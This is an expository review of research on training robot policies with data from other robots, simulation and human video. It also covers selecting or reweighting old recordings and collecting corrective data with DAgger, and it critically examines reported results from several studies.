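*Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that training directly on data from a system with different physics typically makes performance collapse. Abe, Osa and colleagues tested how this risk depends on data quality in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026). They simulated nine four-legged robots, six two-legged ones and one with six legs. Each robot had a million recorded steps of walking forwards and a million of walking backwards at each of several quality levels.

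The expert data came from policies that had finished learning to walk. In the "70% suboptimal" data, 70% of the steps came from early in training, when the robots walked badly, and 30% from late in training. The policy also received a description of each robot's body, such as its size, mass and leg lengths. The network processed each joint separately and combined the results, so it could handle robots with different numbers of joints. The main experiments used IQL, which learns only from recorded actions.

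With expert data for walking forwards, pooling changed almost nothing. The average total reward was 63.30 when each robot trained alone and 63.35 when all 16 trained together. With suboptimal data, the average fell only slightly, from 39.42 to 37.57, but some robots' scores changed greatly. The four-legged Unitree Go2 rose from 13.76 to 52.39, nearly its score with expert data. Two humanoids from the same maker did far worse, with H1 falling from 54.47 to 6.00 and G1 from 78.93 to 0.86. The other 14 robots, including Go2, gained an average of about 7 points. Researchers call losses like those of H1 and G1 negative transfer.

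The four robots that gained most, Go2, Go1, A1 and Badger, had scored only 14 to 16 when trained alone, compared with about 53 on expert data. Most of the other four-legged robots had already learned well and barely changed. The four benefited despite their poor baselines, whereas a poor baseline seemed to prevent the humanoid from benefiting on its flower task. H1 and G1 got worse despite good baselines. However, the two studies used different learning methods and kinds of data, so these results don't refute the threshold.

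The gains may also reflect IQL's failures more than the value of other robots' data. Abe and colleagues repeated the test with TD3+BC, which combines a standard reinforcement learning method with behaviour cloning. Go2 scored 51.97 when trained alone on the same suboptimal data and 52.18 when trained on the pooled data. No robot gained much, six lost more than 10 points, and the average fell from 49.73 to 35.55. Three four-legged robots lost heavily, even though theirs was the most common body type in the collection. The data for Go2, Go1 and A1 was also unusual, because the team had made those robots explore more after the usual settings led them to walk poorly.

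### Do conflicting gradients predict which robots suffer?

Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to gradient conflict, in which an update that helps one robot makes another worse. They measure it using the cosine of the angle between two robots' gradients:

C = (g₁ · g₂) / (length of g₁ × length of g₂)

C is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose one robot's gradient is (1, 0) and the other's is (−0.6, 0.8). Both have a length of 1, so C is −0.6. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), so the component in the first robot's direction falls from 1 to 0.4. If many other robots have gradients that oppose the first robot's, they can cancel that component completely.

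Negative cosines became more common as the share of suboptimal data grew, and as Abe and colleagues expanded the collection from three similar robots to nine and then 16. This fits the pattern of harm across datasets. For each robot, they also calculated the average cosine with all the others and compared it with the change in reward. They report a correlation of 0.815, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

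But that figure uses only the six robots whose reward changed by more than 10 points (four gained and two lost). Across all 16 robots, the correlation is about 0.28. For TD3+BC, it falls from 0.766 for the six most affected robots to about 0.38 for all 16. Leaving out the robots whose reward barely changed removes the cases that could reveal false alarms.

| Robot | Legs | Trained alone | Trained together | Average cosine |
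|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.76 | 52.39 | 0.102 |
| Unitree Go1 | 4 | 14.46 | 40.05 | 0.118 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.00 | 47.81 | 0.070 |
| ANYmal C | 4 | 43.63 | 42.73 | 0.082 |
| Bittle | 4 | 45.68 | 44.92 | 0.080 |
| Talos | 2 | 3.26 | 10.17 | 0.088 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.47 | 6.00 | 0.097 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.93 | 0.86 | 0.088 |

ANYmal B has the lowest average of all 16 robots, yet it lost almost nothing. ANYmal C and Bittle also have lower averages than H1 and G1, the two robots that collapsed. H1's average of 0.097 equals the average for the whole group. An engineer who left out the robots with the lowest averages first would have removed several that were safe to keep before reaching H1 or G1.

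All the average cosines are also positive, so the other robots' gradients pointed slightly in a helpful direction on average. Conflict could still be the cause, because a few strongly conflicting updates at a critical stage of training could do lasting harm without changing the average much. The cosine also ignores the gradients' lengths, so it can't show whether one robot's updates are too small to matter beside the others'. Comparing the direction and length of each robot's gradient with those of the other robots' combined gradient would test the explanation more directly.

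### Grouping robots with similar bodies

To reduce conflict, Abe and colleagues divide the robots into groups before training. They represent each robot as a graph, with its torso, joints and feet as points and the connections between them as lines. They measure how far apart the robots are by comparing both the layout of the graphs and the details of the joints and feet, then cluster similar robots together. In each round of training, the value networks learn from all the robots at once, but the policy learns from one group at a time, in random order.

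This stops the gradients of different groups from cancelling within a single update. But the groups still share one policy, so a later group's update can partly undo an earlier one's. The table shows the average reward on the suboptimal data for walking forwards.

| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| IQL without groups | 37.57 |
| Random groups | 38.73 |
| Groups based mainly on number of legs | 34.45 |
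| Groups based on the graphs | 51.98 |
| IQL without groups, same number of policy updates | 44.20 |

The graphs mattered, since random groups barely helped and simply dividing by body type made things worse. But training by groups also updates the policy several times per round. Ungrouped IQL's score rose to 44.20 with the same number of updates and smaller batches that kept the total amount of data the same. Nearly half of the 14.4-point improvement could therefore have come from extra updates, leaving about 7.8 points for the grouping itself.

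Abe and colleagues report only averages for the grouped policies, so it isn't clear whether H1 and G1 recovered. Even if both returned to the scores they had when each was trained alone, that would explain only about 127 of the 231 points gained across the 16 robots, so other robots must have improved.

Robots with similar bodies tended to produce similar gradients (the correlation across pairs was 0.63), but the researchers measured this on expert data, where pooling had done no harm. *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026) disputes the wider assumption that robots with similar bodies share skills more easily. It reports that a predictor based on how much their bodies differ did not beat simple alternatives. Grouping robots by body can still be useful as a training method, but a team shouldn't rely on physical resemblance to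 decide which robots' recordings are safe to add.

A policy can also train on other robots' data first and the target robot's data afterwards. Abe and colleagues trained a policy on 15 robots, then continued training on the one they had left out. Badger, G1 and the two-legged Cassie learned faster this way than from scratch, although G1 had lost the most when all 16 trained together on poor data. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, likewise found that a robot arm gained most from other robots' recordings when they were used only in the first phase of training.

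## When does data from simulation or human video help?

A simulator can produce thousands of robot runs without wearing out a robot, and people film far more everyday chores than any laboratory could record by teleoperation. But simulated objects don't look or move exactly like real ones, and a person in a video has a different body from the robot's, and the video contains no motor commands for the robot to copy. The usual way to use such data is co-training, and several studies from 2026 examine when it works.

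### Why must a policy tell simulation from reality?

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, analyse co-training for diffusion policies, which refine each action in stages. Training minimises

w × (error on real data) + (1 − w) × (error on simulated data)

where w, the mixing ratio, sets how much the real data counts. They prove that the best refinement at each stage is a weighted average of the one that the real data alone would give and the one that the simulated data alone would give. The weight on the real data is

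w × p_real / (w × p_real + (1 − w) × p_sim)

Here p_real measures how closely the robot's current observation and partly refined action match the real examples, and p_sim does the same for the simulated ones. The match between two observations depends on their features, the numbers the network computes from camera images and joint readings.

Suppose w is 0.1 and p_real is 1. If real and simulated scenes have completely different features, p_sim is close to 0 and the real data's weight is close to 1, so the policy learns nothing from the simulator. If the features are identical, p_sim may also be 1, which gives the real data a weight of only 0.1. The policy will then often choose an action that suits the simulator but not the real robot. If p_sim is 0.05, the real data's weight is 0.69, so the real data has the most influence but the simulated examples still have some.

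Simulation can also fill a gap in coverage. If p_real falls to 0.01 in a state that the real demonstrations mostly missed, while p_sim is still 0.05, the real data's weight in the formula drops to about 2%. The policy then relies almost entirely on the simulated examples, which helps if the simulated action also works on the real robot.

Lei and colleagues call the useful middle case "structured representation alignment". The features of the two sources must be close enough for the policy to share what it learns between them, but different enough for it to adapt its actions to the real world.

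The formula describes a perfect fit to a finite training set, and a policy with such a fit could only reproduce recorded actions. Real networks also blend between examples, so the team tested the idea on a small artificial problem with about 30 target examples and 3,000 from the other source. They aligned the two sources along two of the three input dimensions and varied the distance between them along the third. At a moderate distance, the network learned the target pattern well, even in regions where it had no target examples. When the sources overlapped completely, its predictions fell at random between the two patterns. The distance explained about 50% of the variation in error, and the mixing ratio explained about 20%. Changing the ratio made almost no difference when the sources overlapped completely or were completely separate.

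### Fifty real demonstrations and 3,000 simulated ones

On a real robot, an engineer can choose the mixing ratio, but the network learns the features itself. Lei and colleagues therefore tested how the ratio affects both. They used three tasks: assembling nuts, hanging up a mug and clearing a mug away. For each task, they collected 50 human demonstrations in the target setting and used a program to generate about 3,000 simulated runs.

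Pooling the data counts every run equally, which gives a w of 50/3,050, or 0.016. With a w of 0.1, each target demonstration counts about seven times as much as a simulated run, and with 0.3, about 26 times as much. The team tried eight values of w from 0 to 1. In some tests, they used a second simulator in place of the real world so that they could change the appearance, the physics or both. The best w in these tests was always between 0.016 and 0.3.

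Ratios in roughly the same range also made the features of the two sources more alike, although a small classifier could still identify the source almost perfectly. In most settings, policies with more similar features succeeded more often, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. When the team trained the network to keep the sources apart, average success fell from 52% to 47%.

The exception was the setting where only the physics differed. The objects had different masses, friction and sizes but looked much the same, and more similar features sometimes came with lower success. On two of the three tasks, policies did worse in this setting than when both appearance and physics differed. The difference in appearance seems to have helped by showing the policy which physics applied.

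Lei and colleagues then tried to encourage both properties at once. Their method gives the policy a label for the source of each example and uses a second network to make the remaining features of the two sources more similar. When the robot runs, the method averages the policy's predictions with and without the label. The table gives success rates over 90 trials on a real robot, 30 per task. With real data alone, the rate was 28%.

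| Training method | w = 0.016 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 | Best ratio for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain co-training | 46% | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Features pushed together | 32% | 46% | 37% | 48% |
| Source label | 32% | 50% | 39% | 51% |
| Both | 58% | 58% | 48% | 70% |

The last column corresponds to the averages Lei and colleagues report. It is optimistic because the best ratio for each task was chosen after the trials, and with 30 trials per task, some of the highest scores will be due to luck. At any single ratio, plain co-training beat real data alone by 6 to 18 percentage points. Neither pushing the features together nor adding a label reliably improved on plain co-training, but doing both did at all three ratios. Some of that improvement came from averaging the predictions. Without averaging, the combined method's best-ratio figure was 62%.

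When a team has far more simulated than real data, Lei and colleagues suggest searching for the best share of real data in training between N/(N + M) and √(N/M), where N is the number of real runs and M the number of simulated ones. With 50 real runs and 3,000 simulated ones, that range is 0.016 to 0.13. They advise higher values when the two sources differ a lot.

### Everyday videos of people cooking

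Before training a robot on human video, a team has to convert the person's movements into robot actions. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) treated the right hand as a gripper and used its position and rotation as the action. Their data came from 532 videos, with 28 usable hours in total, of people cooking without trying to move like a robot. Each cook wore a head camera while four or five other cameras filmed the scene, so the team could triangulate the hand's position accurately. Most Internet video has only one viewpoint, so the study tests what such video could offer if software could locate hands in it this accurately.

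The robot learned six tasks, including stacking, pulling and pouring. Each training environment had its own object and background, with 50 robot demonstrations. The team tested the policies in four new environments per task, with 15 attempts in each.

| Robot data per task | Robot data alone | With human video | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 environments, 150 demonstrations | 12.0% | 41.7% | 34% |
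| 5 environments, 250 demonstrations | 32.5% | 53.6% | 31% |
| 10 environments, 500 demonstrations | 53.6% | 66.1% | 27% |

With five environments, adding human video helped as much as doubling the robot data. The gain from human video shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12.5 as robot data grew, mostly because there were fewer failures left to remove. The results varied a lot between tasks, and with ten environments the 95% ranges for the two methods overlapped.

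Human video could help a robot move better, or it could only help it recognise unfamiliar objects. To distinguish these effects, Li and colleagues examined 90 attempts by policies trained on robot data alone and 90 by policies co-trained with human video. On five of the six tasks, every failure with robot data alone was a near miss, in which the robot reached the object but failed by a few centimetres. On these five tasks, the co-trained policies succeeded 82.8% of the time, compared with 29.2% for robot data alone. The team concludes that the videos taught finer movements.

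That gap overstates the usual benefit of co-training, because the team chose environments where co-training had done significantly better. The result is good evidence that the robot learned something more precise than object recognition, but it doesn't prove that the robot learned the movement itself, because misjudging an object's position can also cause a miss of a few centimetres.

The results for pouring, the most complex task, were inconclusive. With robot data alone, the robot struggled even to reach the object, so Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the videos had improved its movements. With three environments, though, human video raised the success rate from 5.0% to 26.7%. The team suspects that its method works less well on complex tasks, where a person's movements differ more from the robot's.

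Adding random errors to the hand positions from human video lowered the robot's success rate. The errors were modelled on those of HaWoR, a program that estimates hand positions from a single camera. On two tasks, average success was 48.3% with no added error, 30.0% with errors half the typical size and 20.0% with errors of the full size. Training with labels from HaWoR itself gave an average of 24.7% across all six tasks, about twice the rate for robot data alone. But the benefit varied by task. Success at stacking was 10%, the same as without human video, and success at pouring was 1.7%, lower than without it.

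HaWoR misplaced hand joints by an average of 19 centimetres. Moving, rotating and scaling each estimated hand to fit the true one reduced the error to 1.6 centimetres. The program therefore gets the hand's shape nearly right but often puts it in the wrong place, especially at the wrong distance from the camera. A robot that copied these positions would close its gripper in the wrong place.

### Matching the cameras but not the movements

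Even with accurate hand positions, human images could fail to help if objects appeared at a different size in them than in the robot's images. An object's width in pixels is its real width times the camera's focal length, divided by its distance. A 10-centimetre cup half a metre away is 138 pixels wide at a focal length of 690 pixels, but only 42 at a focal length of 211. Li and colleagues tried both focal lengths, among others, for the human images. Robot data alone gave 26.2% success at picking up a spatula. Co-training roughly doubled that with the larger focal length, which matched the scale of the robot's images, but gave only 25.0% with the smaller one.

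The policy also needed some separate layers for people and robots. If a network gives a person's view and a robot's view of a cup identical features, and the same final layers turn those features into actions, it produces the same action for both. That action will be wrong for at least one of them if people and robots reach for cups differently. Li and colleagues therefore gave each source its own layers for reading and producing actions. Sharing these layers reduced average success in the three-environment test from 41.5% to 17.5%.

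This fits the theory from Lei and colleagues that identical features cause problems when the right actions differ. Another method, EgoBridge, encourages a network to produce similar features when human and robot actions are similar. A network using EgoBridge averaged 16.6%, compared with 14.7% for a comparable network without it. Li and colleagues think the natural movements in their videos differed too much from the robot's for this matching to be reliable.

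The 145 hours of video recorded in laboratories averaged 19.4%, less than half the average for only 28 hours of cooking video. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of scenes in the cooking videos, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

### What does other data add when robot data is plentiful?

Lin and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute started with much more robot data, 523 hours of demonstrations covering 403 tasks on a pair of Franka arms. They trained 89 policies with different combinations of added data and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. The simulated tests covered 13 familiar tasks and 8 new ones, both in normal conditions and with changed lighting, textures, colours and camera settings.

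| Added data | Familiar tasks, normal conditions | Changed appearance or new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images with questions and answers | No significant change | Better |
| Written descriptions of robot runs | No significant change | Better |
| Recordings of other robots | No significant change | Better |
| Written descriptions of human video | No significant change | Better |
| Movement codes from human video | No significant change | No benefit once robot data was plentiful |
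| FAST codes for robot actions | No significant change | Worse on new tasks |
| VQ-VAE codes for robot actions | No significant change | No clear benefit |

This data helped when the robot had to deal with something its own demonstrations didn't cover. A team that tested only familiar tasks would have concluded that none of it was worth adding. The new tasks were a fairly mild test, however, because their objects and surroundings had appeared in training. In one, the robot had learned to put object A on C and object B on D, and now had to put A on D.

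The three unhelpful types all turn movement into a short series of codes, which the policy learns to predict much as a language model predicts words. For human video, another network first learns codes that describe how one frame changes into the next. Training on these codes improved the policy when robot data was scarce, but the gain faded as the amount of robot data grew. FAST codes preserve nearly all the detail of the robot's own actions, which Lin and colleagues suggest may lead the policy to prioritize exact movements over more general features.

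Written descriptions of human video worked better. GPT-5 described what each hand was doing and which objects it touched, and the policy learned to produce similar descriptions. This text doesn't give exact hand positions, so it avoids the depth errors that hurt the cooking study, but a robot can't learn from it precisely where to put its gripper. Lin and colleagues did not test hand positions, which they think may become useful as estimates improve.

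The helpful data may work partly by preventing forgetting. Each policy began with a model pretrained on images and text, and training only on robot data destroyed its ability to produce language. Question-and-answer data preserved this ability and improved the model's scores on most tests of image understanding. A policy trained on all the helpful types of data had a 72.6% success rate on new simulated tasks. It also learned three long real-world tasks from 200 demonstrations each, completing 90.2% of the work on average.

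### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the robot maker Figure tested a humanoid whose model, Helix 2.5, had first learned from recordings of people in a dataset called Index. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, contributors have uploaded over 16 million videos. Figure's chief executive said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and run the robot there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026).

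爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that, in a blind evaluation, Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) of tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. A version without Index succeeded 9% of the time. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an account of the company's announcement, says both versions had the same design, training settings and task recordings.

Figure had taught the robot all three chores with recordings from other places, so only the homes and objects were new. The result is therefore evidence about unfamiliar states, but it doesn't show that a robot can learn a new chore by watching people.

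The strict scoring makes the difference look larger than it would on single movements. To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys without any safety intervention. A robot with an independent 84% chance of putting away each of 14 toys would clear the room about 9% of the time, while one with a 96% chance per toy would clear it about 56% of the time.

A difference of 47 percentage points over this many trials is far too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. The version without Index started from random weights, so earlier training on any large set of images or robot recordings might have produced some of the gain. The previous model, Helix 02, started from a model trained on images and text, and it achieved a similar success rate in a single home where Figure had collected data, according to 爱范儿. But Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and worked in new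 homes, so the two models differ in too many ways to show what Index contributed. A fairer test would give the same task data to a model already trained on images and text and to another already trained on recordings from other robots.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the chores were. None made up more than 1.90% of Index, but 1.90% would still be about 300,000 videos if Figure measured the share by number of videos and used all 16 million. The two success rates both come from new homes, so they don't show how much harder those homes were than familiar ones.

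### Which gaps can other data fill?

Simulation and human video seem most useful where the target recordings leave gaps, and the amount of target data matters mainly because it determines where those gaps are. A robot trained on 50 or 150 demonstrations has gaps even in the tasks it trained on, so added data can improve its performance on them. With 523 hours of target data, the important gaps are mostly new tasks and changed surroundings. The human videos also raised success on a task with a book from 0% to 23%, so other data can sometimes help a robot that starts below the minimum performance that Wang and colleagues proposed after a hardware upgrade.

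The differences that block transfer are those that change the correct action in ways the policy can't detect, such as an object that looks the same but weighs more, or a hand label that is 19 centimetres off. A large difference in appearance can be harmless or even useful if the network can still match the parts of the two scenes that call for similar actions. Transfer also depends on the task. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a robot that learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone, perhaps because choosing a route depends less on hand shape than grasping does.

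Researchers disagree about when to use the added data. In simulation, Lei and colleagues found that training on both sources together beat training on simulated data first and target data afterwards, by 92.5% to 77% for nut assembly and 49.5% to 21.5% for clearing away the mug. Lin and colleagues favoured using other robots' recordings only at the start, but their model had already learned from images and text and was much larger than the one Lei and colleagues used. The best order may therefore depend on the model as well as the data.

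More demonstrations of the target task reduce the need for human video, but robot data from other tasks may make it more useful. The robotics company Physical Intelligence compared models that were trained on different amounts of robot data before being trained on human data. Without the earlier training, the models' features for people and robots were completely separate. As the robot data became larger and more varied, the features overlapped more and performance in new situations improved, though the overlap may not have caused the improvement.

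## Is it better to choose among old recordings or to collect the missing ones?

When a robot fails at a new task, its team can search existing recordings for better training examples or make new recordings. Searching takes mostly computer time, and collections such as Open X-Embodiment now contain over a million runs. New recordings require a working robot, and often a person beside it, but they can cover states that nobody has recorded.

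### Retrieving recordings that look similar

Retrieval starts from a few demonstrations of the target task. A program converts each moment of these demonstrations and of every old recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises that moment. It keeps the old moments whose embeddings are closest to those of the demonstrations, and the policy trains on them together with the demonstrations.

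Methods differ mainly in what they compare. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them against its own approach. Behavior Retrieval compares states and actions together, FlowRetrieval compares how things move across the camera image, and STRAP uses a general-purpose vision network to match short stretches of video.

An old recording can closely match the current view and still contain the wrong action. Suppose the target task requires the gripper to move 5 centimetres to the right from a certain position. The program retrieves three old moments with almost the same view, but in each the robot moved 5 centimetres to the left. A policy that averages these three with one correct example will move 2.5 centimetres to the left. Three recordings from an unrelated scene would probably have done less harm, because the network would not have associated them with this view.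 *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to open jars counter-clockwise and then has to open one clockwise.

Comparing actions as well as states only partly solves this. In one simulated task from Dass and colleagues, retrieval by state alone found the right tasks but included many poor attempts. Retrieval by action alone rejected more of the poor attempts but often chose the wrong tasks. Behavior Retrieval, which uses both, still retrieved some poor attempts and some wrong tasks.

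### How DataMIL scores a recording

DataMIL estimates how much each recording improves or harms the trained policy, whatever the recording looks like. It gives recording i a score τᵢ and assumes that the scores add up:

predicted performance = sum of τᵢ over the recordings used for training

The most direct way to find the scores is to train many policies on random subsets of the data and see which recordings tend to be in the subsets that produce good policies. For the simulated Meta-World tasks, Dass and colleagues trained 10,000 small policies, each on about 10% of the data, and fitted the scores by linear regression. This took about 8 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and they used the same policies for all 50 tasks.

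Training a large network 10,000 times would be impractical, so for these networks the team gave each recording a weight and calculated how the policy's performance would change if that weight rose slightly. They traced each weight's effect through the last 100 steps of training and averaged the results over 20 or 30 rounds.

Both versions need a measure of performance. Measuring success on a real robot would be too slow, so DataMIL uses the cloning error on target demonstrations held out from training. Experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues showed that held-out error can be a misleading guide to drift, but it seems to work well enough for ranking data. In four simulated tasks, choosing data by actual success rates instead gave only slightly better policies. In one of those tasks, a policy trained on the best-scoring 10% of the data succeeded seven times as often as one trained on everything.

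The team made two changes for large real-world collections. It scored whole runs, because the effect of a single moment was too small to measure reliably. During scoring, it also added half of the target demonstrations to the training data, so that the policy had some experience of the target setting, and measured performance on the other half. The final policy trained on the selected runs and the target demonstrations in equal shares.

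The table compares success rates. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The other rows are tasks on real robots, with old data from Open X-Embodiment. "Unselected" means all the old data for LIBERO and a random sample of it for the real robots.

| Task | Target data only | Unselected | Behavior Retrieval | FlowRetrieval | STRAP | DataMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten LIBERO tasks | 21.5% | 27.7% | 36.4% | 35.4% | 35.0% | 37.8% |
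| Franka arm, ball | 21.4% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Franka arm, pouch | 17.6% | 17.6% | 41.2% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 70.6% |
| Tiago robot, sink | 33.3% | 43.6% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Franka arm, three tasks | 9.4% | 26.6% | 20.3% | 50.0% | 34.4% | 59.4% |

In LIBERO, where all the data comes from one type of robot and camera view, DataMIL was barely better than retrieval. On the real robots it averaged 61.0%, compared with 40.0% for the best retrieval method. Each real task had only 14 to 39 trials, so the differences on single tasks are uncertain. Over all 102 trials, DataMIL succeeded about 62% of the time and FlowRetrieval about 43%, a gap too large to be explained by chance in the trials. But the team used a single random seed for these tests, so retraining the policies might change the result.

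For the pouch task, the five datasets DataMIL used most were all recorded on Franka arms. The retrieval methods often chose recordings of other robots, perhaps because the backgrounds matched better. For the Tiago robot, which did not appear in the old data, DataMIL chose a mixture of recordings of other robots working at a table, filmed from roughly the robot's own viewpoint.

The highest-scoring recordings usually looked similar to the lowest-scoring ones, and often came from the same dataset. This fits the idea that recordings do the most harm when they show different actions in similar states, although Dass and colleagues did not trace the harm to particular actions.

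Scoring about 300,000 runs took three to four days on four A100 processors and required no robot time. The team also had to choose how much data to keep, and knows of no better way than to train policies on different amounts and test them. For the real-robot experiments, it kept 1% or less of the data. In a smaller LIBERO test, DataMIL's advantage largely disappeared when every method kept 20% or more, because they all included most of the useful data.

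### Changing the weights instead of discarding data

A log that includes rewards allows a softer kind of selection. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, studied logs with a few good runs and many poor ones. Cautious offline methods usually penalise a policy equally for departing from any recorded action, so when most of the actions are poor, the policy ends up imitating them. Hong and colleagues multiply each record's penalty by a weight, w(s, a), and choose the weights to maximise

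average of w(s, a) × r(s, a)

over the log. As in the method from Zhan and colleagues, the weights must also be consistent with the physics. Otherwise, all the weight could go to the moment when a robot lifts a lid, and none to the approach that made the lift possible. The method improved existing offline algorithms on 72 imbalanced datasets. It clearly beat an earlier reweighting method when there were few runs and they began from varied states, as is common with human demonstrations.

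When the records have no rewards, a second network can estimate which ones resemble expert behaviour. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, train a classifier to tell expert records from supplementary ones made by novices or half-trained policies. If the classifier gives a probability d that a record came from the expert, the record's weight in cloning is d/(1 − d), which is 9 for d = 0.9 and about 0.11 for d = 0.1. But a good recovery from a state the expert never visited looks unlike expert data. An exact classifier would give it almost no weight, even though such recoveries are a main reason for adding the supplementary data.

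Reweighting also can't create evidence. In the earlier example of a table with ten zones, only 5 of 1,000 recorded steps came from zone 7, where the new task spends half its time. Giving those 5 steps a weight of 100 and the others about 0.5 makes the weighted log match the task. A standard formula for the effective number of samples is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

and here it gives about 20. The weighted log therefore describes the right task, but with roughly the statistical precision of 20 ordinary steps. If zone 7 had no steps, no choice of weights would help.

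### Did the robot choose well, or was the library good?

Some robots reuse one stored recording directly instead of training on many. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Beyond End-Task Success*, used this simpler setting to test how good similarity-based choices of recording are. In simulation, they ran every stored experience in every test scene, 114,500 executions in total. A robot arm had to stack objects or open a door in scenes that differed in layout, lighting, colours and camera angle. It either replayed a recorded path, adjusted to the objects' current positions, or ran a policy cloned from one experience.

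The researchers had tried every alternative, so they could compare each similarity rule with a random choice, the ideal choice for each scene, and the single experience that worked best when used in every scene. The table shows approximate success rates for replayed stacking, converted from the reported scores. The similarity rule in the table compares scenes using the image features of a trained policy.

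| Experiences in the library | Random choice | Similarity rule | Best single experience | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, original scenes | 53% | 32% | 69% | 80% |
| 3, fresh scenes | 63% | 45% | 74% | 88% |
| 10, first set | 55% | 63% | 67% | 82% |
| 10, second set | 62% | 70% | 74% | 86% |
| 50 | 56% | 41% | 70% | 83% |

The better the experience the rule chose most often, the better its results. In the library of 50, the experience it chose most often was the weakest, with an average success rate of 28%. Removing that experience raised the rule's results from well below those of random choice to well above them. This was the clearest case, and not every rule did so badly. One based on the image-recognition network ResNet added some value at all three library sizes.

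Visual similarity contained useful information, but mostly about which scenes were hard. If every experience works in an easy scene and none works in a hard one, a score that separates easy scenes from hard ones predicts every outcome but doesn't help the robot choose an experience. Pathak and Krishna measured the probability that a successful pairing of experience and scene had a better similarity score than a failed one, where 50% is chance. With 50 experiences, this probability was 71–76% across all scenes, but within a single scene it was only 45–52% for four of the five visual rules.

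The rules did worst with cloned image policies. The researchers shuffled each rule's choices among the scenes, which kept how often each experience was used but removed the match between experience and scene. In all 12 cases with a clear difference, the shuffled choices did better than the original ones. These tests used libraries of only three experiences, so results might differ with larger ones. The audit also covers only two simulated tasks, and a bad choice may matter less when a method retrieves thousands of examples for training.

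How well a recorded stacking experience worked in its original scene also had almost no correlation with how well it worked elsewhere (−0.04). Of the 50 experiences, 49 worked at least 80% of the time in their original scene. A rule that tracked past results often found a strong experience after about six scenes, but the robot had to try the experiences to get those results.

### Labelling the states that the robot reaches

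Even an ideal selection rule can only return states that someone has recorded. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), from Ross and colleagues, collects the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to:

1. Train a policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

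After several rounds, the team keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also control the robot part of the time in early rounds, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the data with states that later policies never reach.

This procedure lowers the error rate in the policy's own states, as the bound uTε requires, whereas plain cloning guarantees only T²ε. (T is the number of steps, ε the error rate, and u the most that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over.) Let eᵢ be the error rate of the policy from round i in the states it reaches itself. With enough data in each round and a suitable measure of error, Ross and colleagues show that

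(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N ≤ ε_N + γ_N

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on everything collected over N rounds, and γ_N shrinks towards zero as N grows. At least one policy must be as good as the average, so its error rate in the states it visits is at most ε_N + γ_N. If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT, that policy's extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant.

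Suppose a task has 100 steps, the relevant error rate is 1% for both cloning and DAgger, and any mistake adds at most 3 to the total loss if the expert takes over afterward (u = 3). The bound for cloning is 100, which rules out nothing, while DAgger's is 3 plus the constant. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is 100 and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's. ε_N may also be higher than the error rate on demonstrations, because a single network must act correctly in a wider range of states.

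The bound fits Park and colleagues' finding that a policy's error in the states it visited best predicted its performance. But DAgger assumes that an expert can name the right action for any recorded state. A driver can do this for steering, but few people could specify the movements of two six-joint arms from a photograph. In a common variant of DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong.

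Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence used this variant and described its limits. Taking over from the robot disrupts the run, even experts give inconsistent corrections, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. The team therefore used corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot actions it would not have found by itself.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

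A robot can also learn from its own attempts without a person correcting it, as long as something measures success. In QT-Opt, the grasping project with seven arms, a policy trained on 580,000 stored grasps succeeded 87% of the time. Adding 28,000 grasps by the latest policy raised that to 96%.

The new grasps were less varied than the old ones. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) suggests that they helped because the policy tried actions whose value it had overestimated, and the failures corrected its estimates.

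Collecting the grasps took little human effort because the system checked each one automatically using camera images, and the robots ran unattended at night and at weekends. At the project's average rate, 28,000 grasps would take about 39 robot-hours, or less than six hours with seven arms.

Longer tasks need more supervision. Amin and colleagues trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso using a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over from the robot. The team then used its value function to judge the actions.

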